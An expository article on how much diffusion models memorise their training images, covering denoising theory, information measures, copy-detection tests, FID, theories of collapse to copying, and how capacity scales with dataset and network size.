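# How much a diffusion model retains of its training set, and how that changes with dataset size

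## Diffusion models and what it means to store training data

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that learns from examples, such as photographs, and then produces new ones that resemble them. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes diffusion models and the closely related flow models as the main way to learn and sample complicated data, from images and video to proteins and molecules.

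Every diffusion model learns from a finite set of N training samples. From N photographs, it may learn what photographs in general look like, it may memorize those N photographs, and often it does some of both. The difference matters in practice. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) point to lawsuits over copyrighted images and to patients' clinical pictures in widely used training sets.

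### Learning by removing noise

A training sample is a list of d numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is 3,072. Training starts by spoiling a clean sample x₀ with random noise. The computer draws d numbers z from the standard bell curve (the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1) and adds them at a strength σ, the noise level:

x = x₀ + σz

Some models also shrink x₀ as the noise grows, which changes the formulas below only by a scale factor. At small σ the image hardly changes, and at large σ nothing recognisable remains. The network inside the model, the denoiser D, receives the noisy sample and the noise level and outputs an estimate of the clean sample. Training adjusts the network's P parameters, or weights, to reduce the average squared error over training samples, noise levels and fresh draws of noise:

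loss = average of ‖D(x₀ + σz, σ) − x₀‖²

This error cannot fall to zero, because many clean samples could have produced the same noisy one. The best estimate is the average of the clean samples that could have produced x, each weighted by its probability given x. Suppose the data consist of two equally common values, −1 and +1, and the noisy value is 0.5. At σ = 2 the best estimate is 0.12, close to the overall average of zero. At σ = 1 it is 0.46, and at σ = 0.5 it is 0.96, close to the nearer data value, +1.

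The denoiser's output also fixes the score, which is the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable (formally, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density of noisy samples). The link is Tweedie's identity:

score(x) = (D(x) − x) / σ²

Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves that the score at x equals the best denoiser's output minus x, divided by σ². The density of noisy samples is an average of Gaussians, one centred on each clean sample x₀. The slope of each Gaussian at x is its height there times (x₀ − x)/σ². The score is the average slope divided by the total density. This division turns the heights into the probabilities of each x₀ given x, and the average of x₀ under those probabilities is the best denoiser's output. In the two-value example, the score at 0.5 is +1.86 when σ = 0.5, which points strongly towards +1, and −0.09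 when σ = 2, which points weakly towards the centre.

Generation reverses the process. The program starts from pure noise at the highest noise level, moves the sample a small step in the direction of the score, adds a little fresh noise, lowers σ and repeats. Lu derives the rule by requiring that, at every noise level, the samples have the same distribution as real data with that much noise added. If the score is exact, the finished samples follow the data distribution. A deterministic version leaves out the fresh noise and passes through the same distributions.

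A diffusion model is trained on only N samples. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du et al., 2023) shows that the denoiser minimising the loss exactly on those samples, called the empirical optimum, generates only copies of them. If −1 and +1 in the example are two training samples from a larger distribution, the perfectly fitted model can only end at −1 or +1. Diffusion models produce new images because their networks fall short of this optimum.

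### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right. A random pick from 1,024 images has 10 bits. With natural logarithms the unit becomes the nat, about 1.44 bits.

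The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode outcomes from p with a code designed for q. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the code assumes a fair coin, the code uses 0.53 extra bits per flip. If the coin is fair and the code assumes the biased one, it uses 0.74. Because swapping p and q can change the divergence, it is not a distance in the everyday sense, though it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

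Mutual information measures how much learning one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, write it as the expected divergence between the distribution of one quantity after observing the other and its distribution before. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a faulty display shows the wrong face 10% of the time. If the display shows heads, the probability of heads rises from 50% to 90%, and the divergence between the two distributions is 0.53 bits. A display of tails gives the same figure, so the mutual information between coin and display is 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the display were perfect and 0 if it showed faces at random.

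Applying the same operation to two random objects cannot increase the divergence between them, a rule Lu calls data processing. It follows that no later step can restore mutual information lost in an earlier one. If a second faulty display copies the first, with its own 10% error, it shows the wrong face 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits of information about the coin.

### Copies, the distribution and the particular dataset

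People who say that a diffusion model "retains" its training data may mean that it memorises particular images, so that it can generate copies or near-copies of them. Kriplani and colleagues distinguish pixel-level copying, in which the model reproduces a whole training image almost exactly, from reconstructive copying, in which it reproduces particular objects or people from a training image in a picture whose pixels differ from the original. They add that neither form has a precise mathematical definition.

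Information about the distribution is what the model would also have learned from any other large training set from the same source, for example that faces have two eyes and that skies are usually above fields. A good model should hold a lot of this information.

A diffusion model retains information about its particular dataset when what it learned depends on which samples happened to be in the training set. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as extremely strong dependence on the specific dataset and generalisation as extremely weak dependence. Between those extremes, a model can depend on its dataset without producing a copy of any training sample.

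Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, tested 24 image generators that reproduced essentially none of their training images. They pooled each generator's training images with an equal number of held-out images, then measured the share of generated samples whose nearest image in the pool was a training image. To estimate how large that share could be by chance, they shuffled the "training" and "held-out" labels 199 times, recomputing the share each time. For seven of the 24 generators, the true share was larger than chance would explain, so these generators leaned towards their training images although they did not copy them.

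A much smaller learner shows why the two kinds of information must stay apart. Suppose a source emits numbers that scatter with variance 1 around a true mean, and the learner's only task is to estimate that mean. Its "model" is the average of N numbers. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, calculate the mutual information between this average and any single one of the numbers, when the true mean is fixed:

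½ ln(N/(N−1)) nats

The average holds 0.076 bits about any one number when N = 10 and 0.0007 bits when N = 1,000, because each number moves the average by only 1/N of its own value. But the average holds more information about the source as N grows. If the true mean was drawn at random from a bell curve of variance 1, the average holds ½ log₂(1 + N) bits about it, which is 1.7 bits for N = 10 and 5.0 bits for N = 1,000.

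According to Bu and colleagues, the average holds an infinite amount of information about all N numbers together, an amount that the influence of single samples does not determine.

### Why weights need a stated precision

The information is infinite because the average is treated as an exact real number with endless digits. The training numbers determine every digit, and each further decimal place can add another 3.3 bits. The same problem can arise with a neural network's weights, which are fixed once training ends. Achille and colleagues point out that standard information measures can become degenerate for such a deterministic object.

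To get a finite answer, we have to decide how precisely to measure the quantities involved. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) treats two ways of doing this as interchangeable. The quantities can be treated as numbers of finite precision, as they are inside a computer, or as measurements with a small amount of added Gaussian noise. For the toy learner, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the average gives finite values everywhere.

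| N | Bits about the true mean | Bits about the particular set of N numbers | Bits about any one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 2.84 | 0.50 | 0.0036 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 0.069 | 0.00007 |
| 10,000 | 3.32 | 0.007 | 0.0000007 |

The third and fourth columns count only the information the average holds beyond the true mean. The second and third columns add up to between 3.3 and 3.4 bits in every row. At this precision the average can hold only a limited amount of information, and as N grows, less of it reflects chance features of one dataset and more reflects properties of the source.

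These figures depend on the chosen error. With an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the average of 100 numbers holds 3.3 bits about the particular set instead of 0.5, even though the learner is the same. An amount of information in weights therefore means little unless the precision used to read them is stated, and two amounts are comparable only under the same convention. The toy learner also does not show how much a large network can store. It has one parameter and can reproduce a training number only when N = 1, whereas a network with millions of parameters has room for many samples.

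For real networks the natural question is how much noise the weights can bear. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) uses noise as a dial: with none, the weights may hold everything about the training set, and with enough, nothing survives. Achille and colleagues use the network's task to choose the amount. If disturbing a weight leaves the loss unchanged, that weight holds no information about the task, however many digits the computer stores for it. They fix a reference distribution over weights before seeing the data, and afterwards choose a cloud of noisy weights that makes the following sum as small as possible:

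average loss of the noisy weights + β × KL(noisy weights ‖ reference distribution)

They define the information in the weights as the divergence at the minimum, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes precision. They stress that the reference distribution is an arbitrary choice, like a unit of measurement.

### What the weights hold and what the outputs reveal

Training turns the dataset into weights, and generation turns the weights and fresh random noise into images. The images therefore depend on the dataset only through the weights, as the second display depended on the coin only through the first. By the data-processing rule, even a million images taken together contain no more information about the dataset than the weights do.

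A diffusion model's outputs can reveal much less than its weights hold. Kriplani and colleagues note that even someone who knows the training prompt may find it hard to produce an exact copy, because generation is random, and that it is harder still with a model that takes no prompt. Failing to produce a copy is therefore weak evidence that the weights do not hold the image.

Their own method tests the weights more directly. Before training, they add a grey border of a randomly chosen shade to each image. After training, they give the model the image without its border and have it fill the border in. Nothing in the picture predicts the shade, so a model that gets it right more often than chance must have stored something specific to that image. The test works only on models whose training images had these borders.

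Because weights and outputs differ in this way, researchers have developed separate measures for them. Premkumar (2024), in *Neural Entropy*, estimates how much information a diffusion network supplies in turning noise into data, and observes that a network can produce seemingly endless variations without storing infinitely many images. Pai and colleagues study outputs using model information, the mutual information between a trained model and one sample it generates.

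### Counting copies with the nearest-neighbour test

Most experiments use something simpler than either measure. For each generated image, the experimenter finds its nearest and second-nearest training images, usually by Euclidean distance between pixel values (the square root of the summed squared differences), and takes the ratio

r = distance to the nearest / distance to the second nearest

A generated image counts as memorised if r, its distance from the nearest training image divided by its distance from the second nearest, is below 1/3. An image at distances 2 and 8 has r = 0.25 and counts as memorised, while one at distances 5 and 8 has r = 0.625 and does not. Gu and colleagues take the threshold from earlier work by Yoon and colleagues because it agrees well with human judgements of copying. A model's memorisation rate is the share of its samples that count as memorised.

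The rate does not count how many different training images are reproduced. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) states this limit, and results from Majhi and Bagchi show how much it can matter. They trained a small model on 200 images, drew 500 samples and found 401 copies, using a fixed distance threshold instead of the ratio. Those 401 came from only 128 of the 200 images.

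The test misses partial copies. If a model places a person from one training photograph in front of a new background, most pixels differ and the distance is large. The test can also miss copies with changed colours. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a model reproduces a training image perfectly except that every value is 0.2 higher. The sample would count as a copy only if it differed from the second-nearest training image by more than 0.6 at a typical pixel value, over half the full range. Duplicates in the training set can also hide copying. If an image occurs twice in slightly different versions, a perfect copy is about equally close to both, so r can be near 1.

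Pixel distance can also make a new image look like a copy, because plain images lie close to many others. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, many samples that copy nothing still have small pixel distances to several training images. Comparing the nearest image with other neighbours is meant to correct for this. A common variant, the calibrated distance, divides the distance to the nearest training image by the average distance to a larger group of neighbours.

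Researchers disagree on how well the correction works. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) found the calibrated distance reliable, though it needed tuning. Kriplani and colleagues drew 5,000 samples from a CIFAR-10 model and looked at the ten that scored as the strongest copies. Most were blurry images of nearly one colour that reproduced no distinctive feature of any training image. The calibrated distance may still be useful where copies are common, but where they are rare, most of the images it flags can be false alarms.

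Detecting partial copies requires a different kind of distance. One option is SSCD, a copy-detection network that converts each image into a list of features that changes little when the image is slightly altered. Kriplani and colleagues describe it as the standard for reconstructive copying but advise using it only on data that resemble its training images.

### FID, and why copying improves it

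The usual score for the quality and variety of generated images is FID, the Fréchet inception distance. An image-recognition network, Inception-v3, turns every generated image and every real reference image into 2,048 features. FID then compares the averages m and the covariances C (the spread of the features and their correlations) of the two collections:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

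Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature, and generated images have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

The FID formula does not penalise copying. A program that returned every training image equally often would score zero, the best possible FID, against the training set. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) compares 50,000 generated faces with the same 4,096 images used for training, so it treats FID as a secondary measure. Gu and colleagues also found that models that mostly copy had FID close to its best values.

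*On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) documents the effect in a large public competition between generative models. In almost all the entries that the organisers removed, contestants had deliberately made the model memorise the training set because they knew that this gives a good FID. Across the leaderboards, the correlation between FID and the distance of the samples from the training set exceeded 0.95. Part of this correlation would be expected without memorisation, because a model that captures the real distribution also produces images close to the training data.

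Comparing samples with held-out images can also fail to detect copying. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, distinguish novelty (the absence of copies) from fidelity (how close the samples are to the true distribution). Pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity, and a model that only copies has the reverse. They tracked FID against both training and test images while training on CIFAR-10, and the two curves stayed almost identical to each other as the model went from generating new images to copying training images. The training and test images come from the same source and have nearly the same means and covariances, so samples close to one set are close to the other.

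## How much data stops a perfectly fitted model from copying

Gu and colleagues showed that the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss generates only copies of its training samples. A short calculation shows why, and gives the number of samples that would prevent this. That number is far larger than any real dataset if the denoiser uses the whole noisy image, but a dataset of ordinary size can be enough if the denoiser estimates each pixel from a small patch around it.

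### The empirical optimum as a weighted average

The best estimate of a clean sample is a probability-weighted average of the samples that could have produced the noisy input x. With N training samples x₁, …, x_N, this average has N terms:

D*(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Bayes' rule gives the weights. Before the denoiser receives x, every sample is equally likely, so the weight of sample i is proportional to the probability density of x if sample i produced it. Because the noise is Gaussian, that density depends only on the distance between x and xᵢ:

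wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The resulting D* is the empirical optimum. It has no parameters and needs no training, because it can be computed directly from the training set. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, call a generator that uses it the ideal score machine.

Dividing one weight by another removes the sum and shows what happens as the noise falls:

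ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖²) / 2σ²

If a noisy image lies at a squared distance of 100 from one training image and 102 from another, their weights are almost equal at σ = 10, at 50.2% and 49.8%. At σ = 1 they are 73% and 27%, and at σ = 0.5 they are 98% and 2%. At σ = 0.1 the weight of the more distant image is below 10⁻⁴³. Each tenfold drop in σ multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between the weights by a hundred, so even a tiny difference in distance gives one image nearly all the weight as σ shrinks.

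The noisy image also moves during generation, which speeds up the collapse. The score pulls it towards the weighted average of the training images. As it gets closer to one of them, that image's weight rises and the pull towards it strengthens, which Kamb and Ganguli describe as positive feedback. When σ reaches zero, the average consists of a single training image, and the generated sample is a copy of it.

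### The noise level at which one sample takes over

How early the collapse comes depends on N and d. Take the simplest data, in which all d values are independent and follow a bell curve with variance 1, and let training sample x₁ produce the noisy x. The sum in the weight formula has one term from x₁ and N − 1 terms from the other samples. Since x − x₁ equals σz, and the squared length of z is close to d when d is large, the term from x₁ is about e^(−d/2). For a typical x, the term from any other sample averages e^(−d/2) × (1 + 1/σ²)^(−d/2). Therefore

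(total of all other samples) / (term from x₁) ≈ N × (1 + 1/σ²)^(−d/2)

When this ratio is far above 1, many samples share the weight, and the output hardly depends on which samples were in the training set. Once it falls below 1, x₁ has nearly all the weight.

A few unusually close samples can dominate an average of this kind, so the argument needs a more careful treatment. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, supplied one with the random energy model, a tool from the physics of glass. They worked with data in two Gaussian clusters, each of variance s², and let N and d grow together. They found a sharp transition, which they call collapse. In terms of the noise level it lies at

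σ_c² = s² / (N^(2/d) − 1)

For s = 1, this is the point where the ratio above equals 1. For a 32-by-32 colour image (d = 3,072) and N = 50,000, the formula gives σ_c = 11.9, so the weights concentrate on one training image while the noise is still about twelve times as strong as the data. With a billion samples, σ_c is still 8.6. To delay the collapse until σ = 1, N would have to be 2^1,536, or about 10^462. Biroli and colleagues conclude that avoiding the collapse requires N to grow exponentially with d.

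They also give a criterion for data of any shape, which they justify by comparing volumes. In high dimensions the noisy versions of one training sample lie close to the surface of a ball of radius σ√d around it. At low noise the N balls are separate and cover only a small part of the region that noisy real data would occupy. As σ rises the balls grow until they cover the region, and from then on the noisy training set is practically indistinguishable from noisy real data. The volume that a distribution typically occupies is e raised to its entropy, so the collapse occurs where

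ln N + entropy of the noise = entropy of noisy real data

To test this, Biroli and colleagues trained a network with 25.7 million parameters on small sets of photographs. Two sets held 2,000 ImageNet pictures of lesser pandas and seashores, at 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels, and another held 200 LSUN pictures of churches and conference rooms at 64 by 64. They ran the generation process down to a chosen noise level, made two copies of the partly denoised image, continued each with its own random noise, and recorded how often both ended on the same training image. They also recorded when the nearest training image last changed. Both estimates of the collapse agreed well with the entropy criterion.

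The tests cover only cases in which the network comes close to the empirical optimum. Biroli and colleagues kept N small because a network trained on more images could not reproduce the sharp weights that the optimum has at low noise. When they trained the same network on 40,000 LSUN images instead of 200, it generated new images. They write that diffusion models avoid the collapse in practice because, with a large enough dataset, they learn a smoother score than the exact one.

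Other kinds of diffusion model behave the same way if fitted perfectly. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same collapse criterion for models of discrete data. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that N^(2/d) also controls the collapse in models that generate several coupled kinds of data.

### Estimating each pixel from part of the image

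In the calculation so far, the denoiser can use all d noisy values at once, which many networks cannot easily do. A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of input pixels and applies the same filters at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the denoiser with the lowest training loss under these two restrictions.

Using the same rule at every position does little on its own. The best denoiser under that restriction behaves as if the training set also contained every shifted version of every image, and it can generate only shifted copies. Limiting the neighbourhood changes much more. For each pixel, the best denoiser compares only the patch around that pixel with the corresponding patch of every training image:

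wᵢ(pixel) = exp(−‖patch of x − patch of xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / (the same expression summed over all training images)

The estimate for the pixel is the average of its value over the training images, using these weights. Because each pixel has its own weights, the eye of a generated face may come from one photograph and the chin from another. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic and calculate that exponentially many mosaics are possible. When both restrictions apply, a patch can also come from a different position in the training image.

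These formulas predict individual images. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained convolutional network the same starting noise and compared the outputs pixel by pixel, after adjusting the patch size at each noise level. The median r², the share of the variation in the network's pixel values explained by the formula, was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four standard image sets. On CIFAR-10 it fell to about 0.77 for networks with attention layers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image. The theory also reproduces the diffusion models' familiar error of generating bodies with the wrong number of limbs, because late in generation the patches are too small to coordinate one part of a body with another.

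### Comparing the information in a view with ln N

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, extend this to any restriction on what the denoiser can use. In their Bayesian information restricted diffusion (BIRD) models, the estimate for each pixel depends on a view of the noisy image, which may be a patch, another projection of the image or a randomly degraded reading of it. As before, the weight of each training sample is the probability that it produced the view.

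Let I be the mutual information between the view and a clean sample from the true distribution. Singling out one of N equally likely samples takes ln N nats. If the view carries more than that, it identifies a single training sample, and if it carries less, several samples remain plausible. Hunt and colleagues prove that the entropy of the weights, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is

- ln N − I when I is below ln N (the model generalises);
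- zero when I is at or above ln N (the model memorises).

An entropy of ln N − I corresponds to about N × e^(−I) samples sharing the weight. For independent Gaussian values with variance 1 and a view of n of them,

I = (n/2) ln(1 + 1/σ²)

When the view is the whole noisy image (n = d), N × e^(−I) is the same ratio that located the collapse in the previous calculation. Hunt and colleagues show that this case is the entropy criterion of Biroli and colleagues, because the entropy of the noisy data minus the entropy of the noise is the mutual information between the noisy image and the clean one. Biroli and colleagues had calculated the transition exactly only for Gaussian data and argued that it held generally, and the newer proof confirms this.

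Here "memorises" means that, for one pixel at one noise level, the weights concentrate on a single training sample, which is a narrower meaning than in a count of copied images. If the view is the whole image, the weights for every pixel concentrate on the same sample and the result is a copy. If the views are small patches, the weights for neighbouring pixels can concentrate on different samples, and the generated image may be a mosaic that the nearest-neighbour test would count as new.

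One half of the criterion follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result about error-free communication. It implies that a view can identify the right sample reliably only if it carries at least ln N nats. To show the other half, that the model generalises whenever the view carries less, Hunt and colleagues also used the random energy model. Their proof assumes independent training samples, a very large ln N, and an amount of information that varies little from one view to the next. It needs stronger assumptions when the views are noisy versions of the training images themselves. The errors shrink slowly, in proportion to ln(ln N)/ln N. This ratio is 0.22 for N = 50,000 and 0.15 for N = 1 billion, so the boundary is likely to be gradual at realistic dataset sizes.

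### How large a patch can be

By the formula for independent values, a whole 32-by-32 colour image carries 1,536 × ln 2, or about 1,065 nats, at σ = 1. A 5-by-5 patch has 75 values and carries about 26 nats. Both views exceed ln N at this noise level, since ln N is 10.8 for 50,000 samples and 20.7 for a billion. For ln N to match the information in the view, N would have to be about 200 billion for the patch and 10^462 for the whole image.

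| Noise level σ | Nats in the whole image | Nats in a 5×5 patch | Largest safe patch side, N = 50,000 | Largest safe patch side, N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.4 | 26.9 | whole image |
| 5 | 60 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 343 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 1,065 | 26 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2,472 | 60 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The last two columns give the side length, in pixels, of a square patch that carries exactly ln N nats, which Hunt and colleagues call the critical patch size. At σ = 2 and N = 50,000, a 5-by-5 patch is just below the critical size, and about 12 training samples share the weight.

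Real pixels are not independent, and a patch of similar pixels carries much less information than the table suggests. In the extreme case where all 75 values are always equal, a 5-by-5 patch at σ = 1 carries only 2.2 nats, because the patch amounts to 75 noisy readings of one number. For real images the exact information is hard to calculate, but it cannot exceed that of Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix C:

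I ≤ ½ Tr ln(1 + C/σ²)

Here 1 stands for the identity matrix. The covariances of real patches therefore give a patch size below which the theory rules out memorisation.

The critical patch size grows with the noise for any kind of data, because a larger patch carries more information and more noise removes information. A local denoiser can use almost the whole image at the start of generation, when the noise is strong, but has to use smaller patches as the noise falls. Trained networks also settle the broad layout of an image before the fine detail.

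A patch that is too small leaves out useful surroundings. Hunt and colleagues denoised one training image and one test image at σ = 1 with patches of several sizes. With a side of 5, the results on both images were equally poor for this reason. A side of 7 worked best on the test image. With a side of 15, the denoiser restored the training image perfectly but did badly on the test image, because it was now just finding the nearest training patch. In high dimensions the best patch size is generally close to the critical one, and Hunt and colleagues describe generation as proceeding at the edge of memorisation.

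### Larger images and their spectra

Larger images need larger patches, at least when the noise is strong. The patch size a denoiser needs depends on the image's power spectrum, which gives the strength of variation at each spatial frequency k, from broad shapes at low k to fine detail at high k. For natural images the power falls off roughly as A/k^α, where Hunt and colleagues write α = 2 − ε, with ε typically between 0.1 and 0.3. At α = 2 the images are scale-invariant, meaning every doubling of frequency covers the same amount of variation.

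Noise has the same power at all frequencies, so it hides the detail above the frequency at which A/k^α equals σ². The inverse of that frequency is a length, which Hunt and colleagues call the spectral scale:

L_spec = (σ²/A)^(1/α)

To work reasonably well, a local denoiser needs a patch roughly as large as the radius over which the best linear denoiser averages pixels. At high noise, the critical patch size grows in proportion to σ√(ln N). For independent single-valued pixels, this follows from replacing ln(1 + 1/σ²) with 1/σ², which is accurate when σ is large. Hunt and colleagues prove the same scaling for a wide class of images.

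If α = 2, the patch size that the denoiser needs and the largest one that avoids memorisation both grow in proportion to σ. A training set that is large enough for small images is then large enough for images of any size. If α is slightly below 2, the required patch grows a little faster than the critical one, and keeping up requires

ln N ∝ (image side)^ε

With ε = 0.1, increasing the image side from 32 to 1,024 pixels multiplies the required ln N by 1.41. If 50,000 samples were just enough at the smaller size, about 4.4 million would be enough at the larger one. With ε = 0.3, however, the factor is 2.83, and the larger size would need roughly 20 trillion samples. These figures assume the proportionality is exact, while the true constants depend on the data. In their measurements on small images, Hunt and colleagues saw little sign of the required patch outgrowing the critical one, but they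 note that the gap may widen for very large images.

Meeting this condition does not guarantee good images either, because the power spectrum captures only how pairs of pixels vary together. Real images also contain longer-range structure, such as the match between a person's two arms. Earlier work found that choosing patches by the spectral scale fails on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose statistics are far from Gaussian.

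### Tests on CIFAR-10 and CelebA

Hunt and colleagues tested the ln N criterion on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, using 32-by-32-pixel images. They took 5-by-5 patches and training sets of 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 images, so ln N ranged from 5.5 to 9.7. For noise variances σ² from 0.001 to about 32, they calculated the weights of all training patches and the entropy of those weights. They plotted ln N minus this entropy, which measures how much the view had narrowed down the choice of sample.

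In theory, this quantity should follow the mutual information at high noise, whatever the value of N, and then level off at ln N. The measured curves did this for both image sets. For real photographs, the comparison was with the Gaussian upper limit, so it supports the overall shape but does not show exactly where the boundary lies. The evidence is stronger for artificial data whose mutual information is known. In one test, which used 10,000 samples from a Gaussian distribution with the covariances of real faces, the measured information matched the exact value at all patch sizes and noise levels where it was well below ln N.

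These experiments check the formula for a local denoiser's weights without using a neural network. To find out whether real networks behave like local denoisers, Hunt and colleagues trained U-Nets (convolutional networks that process an image at several resolutions) with attention layers, and diffusion transformers, which rely on attention throughout. Each network learned from 10,000 images. They chose the local denoiser's patch sizes to give the lowest error on about 2,000 held-out images, without using the networks' outputs. They then compared the images that the networks and the local denoiser produced from the same starting noise.

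| Image set | Transformer r², 30 epochs | Transformer r², 400 epochs | U-Net r², 30 epochs | U-Net r², 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| CelebA (64×64) | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.916 |
| MNIST | 0.899 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.800 |

Agreement, measured by median r², peaked near 0.9 at around 10 to 30 epochs (passes through the training set) and then slowly declined. For the transformer, 30 epochs is about 4,700 training steps. At this stage, networks trained on two separate sets of 10,000 images also produced nearly the same picture from the same noise, as did the local denoisers built from the two sets. Early in training, the networks' outputs therefore reflected the source much more than the particular dataset.

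Hunt and colleagues report that the images changed more visibly than the fall in r², a pixel-based score, suggests after 30 epochs. Longer training turned the patch mosaics into coherent objects, but the transformer's outputs still depended little on which set of 10,000 images it had learned from. The later departure from the local theory shows that the networks had learned to coordinate distant parts of an image, which local patches cannot do, so it is not in itself a sign of copying.

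### Learning dynamics and other biases

A BIRD model is the best possible denoiser for a given view, so the theory does not describe learning. It cannot predict when in training a network will begin to copy, or whether the network has enough parameters to copy at all. Hunt and colleagues list learning dynamics and other architectural biases as limitations of their work. Their example of such a bias is a preference for simple linear functions, which trained networks may have but which cannot be expressed as a restriction on the view. This kind of bias could keep a network from copying even if its view carried far more than ln N nats.

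The patch size is also unexplained for networks with attention. The architecture of a small convolutional network limits how far information can travel, but a diffusion transformer can use the entire noisy image from its first training step. The empirical optimum copies because it has this same unrestricted access. The theory gives the patch size at which a local denoiser works best, and the experiments show that transformers resemble such a denoiser early in training, but neither explains why training produces this resemblance.

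## How much a network of a given size can store

A trained network must store whatever it copies in its P parameters, whereas the empirical optimum is computed directly from the training samples. If P is too small, the network cannot copy the whole training set, however long it trains.

### One stored value per parameter

The simplest estimate assumes that each parameter can store one number. A training set consists of N × d numbers, so the largest set that a network can hold is

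N = P / d

Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, applied this count to CommonCanvas, a family of text-to-image models trained on Creative Commons photographs. In these latent diffusion models, a previously trained encoder compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and the diffusion model learns to denoise latents. A 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 values, while its latent has d = 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096.

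The smaller CommonCanvas model, which uses the 866-million-parameter denoiser design of Stable Diffusion 2, can hold about 211,000 images by this count. The larger one, which uses the 2,567-million-parameter design of Stable Diffusion XL, can hold about 627,000. The commercially licensed part of the training data alone has roughly 25 million images. Cooper concluded that overfitting should become noticeable only when the dataset shrinks to around a million images. In a test with smaller datasets, quality scores on MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, hardly changed with as few as about 10 million training images but worsened at 1 million. This loosely fits the estimate, though the scores don't measure how many training images the model copies.

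Cooper names two weaknesses of the estimate. First, it treats the data as incompressible, but natural images can be compressed, although the encoder has already removed much of their redundancy. Second, it depends on resolution. A 512-by-512 image has a latent of 16,384 values, so the count for the smaller model drops to about 53,000 images, even though a sharper picture of the same scene does not contain four times as much information.

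Counting in numbers is also a problem because a number has no fixed information content. A pixel value in an ordinary image file takes 8 bits and a parameter in a common low-precision format takes 16, but training may use only a fraction of those 16. A better estimate requires knowing how many bits training actually stores in a parameter.

### Measuring capacity in bits

The capacity of a network is the most information about particular samples that training can make it store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it for language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A model can predict a token in ordinary text because it has memorised the passage or because it has learned grammar and facts. Morris and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by training on random strings of 64 tokens, with each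 token drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. No part of such a string helps to predict the rest, so a model that predicts the training strings better than chance must have stored information about them.

A uniformly random choice among 2,048 tokens carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits and N strings carry 704N. A model that gives the correct token probability p shortens its code from 11 bits to −log₂ p bits. The amount stored is the total saving:

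bits stored = 704N − (sum of −log₂ p over all training tokens)

A model that gives every possible token equal probability has stored nothing about the strings. If it gives each correct token a probability of one half, specifying a string still takes 64 bits, so the model has stored the other 640.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, using five random seeds per setting. Models with enough capacity stored small datasets completely. As the dataset grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, and they used this plateau as their estimate of the model's capacity. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model for which they list a capacity has 6.86 million parameters and stored 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 strings.

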